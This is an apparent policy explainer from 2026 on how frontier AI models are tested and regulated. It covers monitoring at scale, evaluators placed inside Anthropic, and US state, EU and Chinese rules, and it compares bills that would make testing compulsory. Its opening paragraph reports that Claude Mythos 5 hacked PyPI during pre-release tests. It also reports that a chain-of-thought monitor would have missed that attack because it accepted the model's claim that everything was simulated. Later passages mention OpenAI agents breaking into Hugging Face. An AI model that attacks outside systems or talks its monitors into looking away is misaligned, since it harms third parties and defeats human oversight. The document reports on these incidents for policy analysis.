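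Monitoring is difficult at this scale. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models in tests. But Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch the attack. In voluntary guidance in October, US agencies advised companies not to rely on AI monitors alone and to plan in advance when to shut a test down.

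### Models that customers never see

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the company runs before release. A model can therefore do harm while it is still inside the company. A test required only at release may come months after the danger begins, or never if the company doesn't release the model.

One of the four incidents involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. After its own incident, AISI warned that harm may come from capable agents working inside a laboratory as well as from people who misuse public models.

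A rule that requires strict testing only before release also gives a company a reason to keep its best model for internal use. The company can still use that model to write code and speed up AI research, which is the use that matters most for how soon AGI arrives. Its staff may also give the model more access to sensitive systems than any customer could.

Testing before internal use closes part of this gap. Before staff use GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends and can block its internal use. Outsiders can also examine internal models at intervals. In a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports every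 three to six months, but METR's review of the models as of July 15 came out on November 5, almost four months later.

### Evaluators inside the company

One way to shorten that delay is to station outsiders in the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For a 2025 review, METR had relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

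Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say when its conclusions depended on missing evidence, so readers know that the evidence exists. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of it could be read in more than one way.

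The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic has little financial influence over METR, which took no payment for the October assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it has more influence through its control of access. METR's separate investigation of the hacking incidents began with an eight-week agreement that can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic has said it will allow as much time as METR needs, but nothing described in the agreement requires it to.

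A few small organisations do much of this work. METR has staff inside Anthropic, is investigating the company's hacking incidents, and is due to review AISI's as well. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on such groups, and ask why they do not use more established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about securing networks, but have less experience of judging whether a model is deceiving its testers. Money is becoming less of a constraint for METR, which secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Security is a harder problem, because an evaluator with employee-like access to a frontier company is an obvious target for anyone who wants that company's secrets. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

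## What laws and government orders now require

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after giving it the company's highest danger rating for cyberattacks. No American law prohibited the release of a model with that rating. Several governments now have rules for frontier models, but most of them require developers to document and disclose information.

A rule can require a developer to publish a safety plan, run tests, admit an outside tester, or pass a test before release. Only the last requirement can stop a release because of a test result. A developer that publishes a plan may still test its models badly, and one that admits outside testers may ignore their findings.

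**Which rules impose which duties (December 2026)**

| Rule | Publish a safety plan | Run tests | Admit an outside tester | Pass before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 and CAISI agreements | No | No | Voluntary | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, of the developer's choice | No, but it must disclose any use of one | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes, of the developer's choice | No, but it must disclose any use of one | No |
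| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes, of the developer's choice | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary only, under the code | Yes | Under the code, with exceptions | Under the code, by the developer's own standard |
| China's rules for public AI services | No | Yes, mainly of content | Yes, the regulator | Yes, mainly on content |

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

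Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, made government review of the strongest AI models voluntary. According to CSIS, the White House began considering such review because of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic had given that model a restricted release about two months before the order. Also before the order, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had spoken of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe".

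*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with one danger, hacking. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

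Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section to block a release, but they keep any powers other laws give them, and Congress can still create a licence. CSIS reports that ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. Restricting access by citizenship is a poor substitute for judging whether a model is safe to release.

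The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), but the White House did not publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at a White House briefing agreed to the arrangement, though only a handful attended.

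Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30 days, the company would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap because a developer cannot recall an open model after release.

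Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, but a company may have used such a model internally for months by then. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects experts' comments on the order. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that a company never intends to release. Theo Bearman warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Thirty days is enough to run an existing test, which took AISI four days, but not to build a new one, which took five months.

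The government may also lack the staff to use the time well. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is reasonable to keep the benchmark questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them. It is much harder to see why the government should withhold which kinds of model the framework covers or what it expects after a bad result.

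On September 29 the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, a two-page accord signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and by OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord is broader in scope than the executive order because its controls apply during training as well as deployment and cover biological and chemical threats. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

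### What CAISI's agreements add

CAISI, the US testing body, was already testing models under agreements with developers before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. This lets CAISI test for more than hacking and continue testing a model after its release.

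A developer can decline to take part, and CAISI has no power to delay a model it considers dangerous. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI did publish some of its work, including security flaws it found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, however, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that open findings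 help other researchers and developers.

A project announced in October supports Budd's argument. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed 600 chemistry questions with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale is withholding the questions so that models cannot learn them, but has described how about 30 frontier models responded. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. Developers that had no part in the project can now check their own models for the same fault.

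### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to *large frontier developers*, the companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds. The law is not explicitly limited to companies based in California, and in *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, Crowell & Moring expects the state to enforce it against any company that sells AI products there.

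The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each company chooses its own tests and danger thresholds.

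The requirement to comply is the most important part of that duty because it makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding. If a company's framework promises an outside test before each release, skipping the test breaks the law. But SB 53 requires less of a company that promises less, and a company can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it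 sets. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model before release, but SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the developer from using it.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers do not face this penalty, although they too must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

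New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers much the same companies. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing or not correcting false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That comes to only $365,000 a year, so the public list may be the stronger incentive.

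According to CSIS, the first version of New York's law required outside testing, but the signed version did not, after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York also dropped protection for whistleblowers, which California kept. Dropping that protection was a mistake, because a law that leaves testing to the company depends heavily on employees who can report poor tests.

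Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits starting in 2028, and uses California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. An audit need not include new tests of the model. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan largely from records and interviews, and could approve a company that followed a weak plan. Yearly audits may also come too late for models that developers replace every few months.

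### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. Developers must have technical documentation and a copyright policy for all but the smallest of these models. If a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers may do the evaluations themselves.

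A voluntary code of practice details how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that do not sign it must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, and agree to release it only if they judge those risks acceptable. This is close to requiring models to pass a safety test, but each company sets its own standard for passing.

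The code also requires companies to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified experts. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations do this work. CSIS reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

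The code sets shorter deadlines for some incidents than California does, and it covers more kinds of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European rules seem much more likely to cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which California did not count as a reportable incident.

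The EU also has the strongest powers to act on a bad result. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

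The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring and are separate from those for general-purpose models.

### China

China comes closest to requiring AI models to pass a test before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is officially a filing, regulators test the model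 themselves, and companies normally wait for their approval before launching.

A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists the 31 risks that the tests check for, including content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

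These tests mostly check what a chatbot tells its users. A model could pass them and still be able to take over a company's network if someone removed its safeguards. The Measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model used only internally. China's system shows that a government can make companies wait for a test result, even in a fast-moving industry, but also how a government can use that power to control speech.

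### Compliance and cost

Most of these rules are too new to have much of a record. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly, anonymised reports on safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. These will count the incidents developers report, leaving out any they should have reported but didn't.

The record on voluntary promises is poor. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Another scorecard, which graded companies on the safety commitments they made in Seoul in 2024, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Both scorecards depend partly on what companies choose to publish, so a low grade may reflect secrecy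 as well as weak testing. Either problem is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

Fines may do little to change this in the United States. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its July 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year. The EU's maximum, 3% of revenue, would be almost $2 billion. Fines for several violations could add up in California, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but a company that weighed only the fine against the profits from an early release would seldom wait.

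Disclosure costs these companies little, since most already publish system cards and California accepts those in place of a separate report. Outside testing costs more but is still cheap for companies this large. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, or $500,000 if such an expert costs $1 million a year. Delay is far more expensive. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, releasing it 30 days later would cost about $270 million in sales. A developer can avoid much of that loss if the government tests the model while the developer is still running its own checks.

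## Proposals to make testing compulsory and to let governments block a release

Under current American law, no official can stop a model's release because of a bad test result. Members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic have all proposed going further. Their proposals differ mainly in who tests a model, how long the tester has, and who can stop the release. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

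**Proposals for compulsory testing (early December 2026)**

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who can stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | NSA | From at least 21 days before release | Nobody | Introduced in July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) | Department of Energy | Before deployment | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Introduced in 2025; sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
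| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before release, within a legal deadline | Nobody | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | Regularly, starting within six months of enactment | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Company proposal |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Undecided | Undecided | The government, subject to a court challenge | No published text; talks stalled in September |
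| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | Continuously, in the July version | The government | July version in House committees; revision published |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release | A new regulator, by withholding approval | Announced December 3 |

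### Testing without a power to block

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, put forward the Secure AI Act in July. A developer would have to give the NSA a working copy of a covered model at least 21 days before release, including its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. After a seven-day warning, a developer that refused would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. But release would not need government approval, as King & Spalding points out, and developers could ignore the NSA's guidance. If fined only the minimum, a large company in a hurry might simply pay. Sending the weights to the government would also create a second place where spies could steal them.

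Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal propose stricter treatment of companies that refuse testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A company that took part and got a bad result could still release the model. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote in September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. They told Senate leaders, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

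OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the rule most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

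In September OpenAI asked Congress for further measures, including prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls and compulsory "gates" before deployment that check whether a model behaves as intended, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A gate is stronger than the June blueprint only if a model that fails cannot be released and someone other than its developer decides whether it failed.

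### Proposals with a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that governments should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei had not wanted this in 2023 or 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might then have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure first. Amodei thinks the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview have since shown that such rules are needed.

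This is the argument for waiting for better evidence, but Amodei's essay also shows the risk of waiting. He fears that governments' first steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. Aviation is a mixed precedent too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The framework Anthropic published with the essay covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's own risk report. Anthropic offers several options for what should follow. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, chose an evaluator who was unqualified or not independent, or gave the evaluator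 too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

In September, Senate negotiators (Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar) discussed a different approach, a *duty of care*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and that the government could block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the negotiators also considered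 letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. A duty of care can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw, but developers may not know what counts as reasonable until a court rules. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests, and by September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

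In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess developers' practices. Each of the largest developers would have to choose and hire one of these organisations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, explains that the organisations would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and that if one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

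Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them with the revised FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require a licence for each release of an advanced model. Schiff had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he argued that only a law could impose them on every company.

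Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act. Their November 19 outline promised civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

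The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A much milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track such research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the emergency power would begin almost at once. If the median date for AGI is two years away and the chance of arrival is constant from year to year, AGI has a 41% chance of arriving during those 18 months. With a median of seven years, the chance is 14%. A shorter delay would help only if the government could hire evaluators and write standards faster. The government could also begin with the risks for which tests already exist.

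Emergency powers need a practical way to turn a model off. A bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would make AI companies build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate. This could stop a model running on the company's own computers, but probably not a stolen copy or one that users have downloaded. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on the shutdown proposals from California and Congress in November, criticizes them for not defining what evidence should trigger a shutdown and asks whether anyone has tested the procedure. Regular drills would test it. Defining the evidence is harder, because a narrow definition may miss a new kind of emergency and a broad one is easier to misuse.

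Leading AI companies have instead proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. According to King & Spalding, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Such a body could pay industry salaries and change its rules quickly. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve its rules, and most brokers have to join. Without similar supervision, an AI version would let companies set the standards for their own products.

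### A disputed finding on day 15

Suppose a developer plans to release a model after 21 days of outside testing. On day 15 the tester finds that the model, even with its safeguards on, can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer objects that the volunteers in the test had more laboratory training than real novices.

Under the Secure AI Act, the NSA would send the developer its advice. The developer could still release the model on day 21 without a fine, because it had given the agency access. The bill has no procedure for settling the disagreement and does not require the developer to delay the release until tests are finished. OpenAI's June blueprint would also allow the release, but the public would see CAISI's warning and the developer's answer, which could influence customers, insurers and courts. Khan thinks such pressure can work for most risks but not for catastrophic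 ones, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo an attack.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency act on the evaluator's finding. In one version, the agency would have to sue the developer rather than rely on its own opinion of the risk. If the danger was imminent, the agency might get a temporary ban, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework lets the agency act when models pose a significant risk "as deployed". A developer could argue that this excludes a model that has not been released, so a law based on the framework would need clearer wording. Failing to complete a required evaluation would itself be a violation, but the framework does not set a testing period before each release, so a law would also have to say when the evaluation was due.

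The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary block the release directly. Government evaluators would also test the model before the company's staff used it and might find the problem months earlier. If the evaluators had not finished by day 21, the secretary would have to decide on the evidence so far. For the first 18 months after passage, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power, and the developer could argue that a disputed test result is not an immediate danger.

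Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it, so a dispute or an unfinished test would delay the release. The developer would lose sales each day and have a strong reason to cooperate, but the regulator would have little reason to hurry. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to cooperate, because it gains if CAISI runs out of time.

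Whether an unfinished test should delay a release depends on the possible harm. A 30-day delay might cost Anthropic about $270 million in sales. If a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, the delay would be justified by lowering the chance of an attack by more than 0.27 percentage points. A serious finding about a virus could easily justify a delay on this basis, but a dispute over whether a model writes slightly better scam emails would not. It makes sense to require approval for a short list of the worst risks and to let other releases go ahead when the deadline passes. The regulator should also face a limit on how often it can extend a test, because repeated extensions could amount to a ban without anyone having to justify one.

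### Whether the government could do the job

A president probably cannot make testing compulsory without Congress. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, examine three laws that a president might use. They dismiss two, on economic emergencies and on communications, because courts would probably reject stretching either law that far. The third, the Defense Production Act, lets the government put defence orders first, support the production of critical goods and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier think none of these powers clearly covers forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting.

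They propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, a federal fund could help hospitals, local governments and other likely targets prepare. Executive Order 14409, issued the month after they wrote, also relies on voluntary access. Their legal objection does not apply to a law passed by Congress. Their voluntary scheme depends on companies fearing blame for an attack, which may not be enough to persuade a company that is losing customers to a rival and badly needs a new model.

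Another objection is that regulators are too slow and know too little about the technology, which Amodei accepts is often true. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, regulators still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A legal deadline does not guarantee that the rules will be ready or any good. The deadline is most realistic for biological and cyber risks, where testers have some experience. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself.

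There are also too few testers. Five developers each releasing six major models a year would need 30 tests. If each test took 30 days and the release dates were random, more than three tests would be under way about a quarter of the time, so an agency with three teams would often fall behind. Delays would be worse in practice, because companies tend to release models soon after their rivals do. Khan estimates that the June House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects testing to be limited more by a shortage of experts than by computing power. A law could cover only the most capable models at first and add others as the agency grows.

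### Who benefits from the rules

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three groups to keep compliance costs from favouring large companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but only about five companies would need a licensed verifier. These companies have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years, so the cost should not threaten them. Khan worries about the next company to reach such a threshold, which would suddenly face the full cost while competing with rivals that already have compliance departments. Public funding for a company's first evaluation would reduce that problem.

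Developers may also choose lenient evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would let developers pick their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be rehired has a reason not to find a model too dangerous. The Act's licensing rules would require evaluators to be independent of the developer, but they would not remove this incentive. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer.

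Khan asks why the government should not do the testing itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The Washington Examiner article argues that funding CAISI to run the tests is not enough because the tests do not exist yet. But private verifiers would have to develop them too. Government testers would avoid the conflict of interest over payment and have easier access to secret information about weapons, while private ones could offer higher salaries and try several methods. Using both would be sensible for the most dangerous models, as long as a company could not discard the less favourable result.

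To keep a government from using a blocking power against its critics, Anthropic suggests limiting the agency to a fixed list of violations, making it go to court, and holding equally capable models to the same standards. These limits would make political misuse harder, but they would also make the independent evaluator's judgement decisive. If the evaluator missed a danger that government scientists had found, the agency might have no grounds to act. The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by giving the decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. It would be reasonable to require quick court review and published reasons, with secret details removed, in exchange for that power.

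### Whether federal law should replace state law

Supporters of preemption argue that frontier AI is a national issue and that companies should not have to follow many different state laws. OpenAI favours what it calls *reverse federalism*, in which states develop rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally, overriding state laws on the same risks. The September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Republican support has partly depended on preemption. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption before persuading Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their June draft included a three-year suspension of state laws, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

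Khan warns that Congress can displace a state law on the day a bill takes effect, while CAISI may need years to develop the tests meant to replace it. In the meantime, developers might face neither set of rules. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the functions that Congress took over. Congress could also keep each state rule in force until the federal replacement was working. The three bills under consideration in December would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

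### Who supports compulsory testing

Twenty organisations sent a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, testing before both internal and public deployment, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Their demand that government set the standards rules out a body like FINRA if companies control it.

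Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell also wants federal standards and "continuous" testing by government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her October framework has no legislative text and leaves penalties to be decided later. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers "independent judges" of AI safety and a single federal standard.

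Solender reports that President Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". The White House still wants some outside scrutiny, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licence as a formal version of the administration's current approach. But a licence required by law would bind a company that refused to cooperate, and would remain in force if the administration lost interest.

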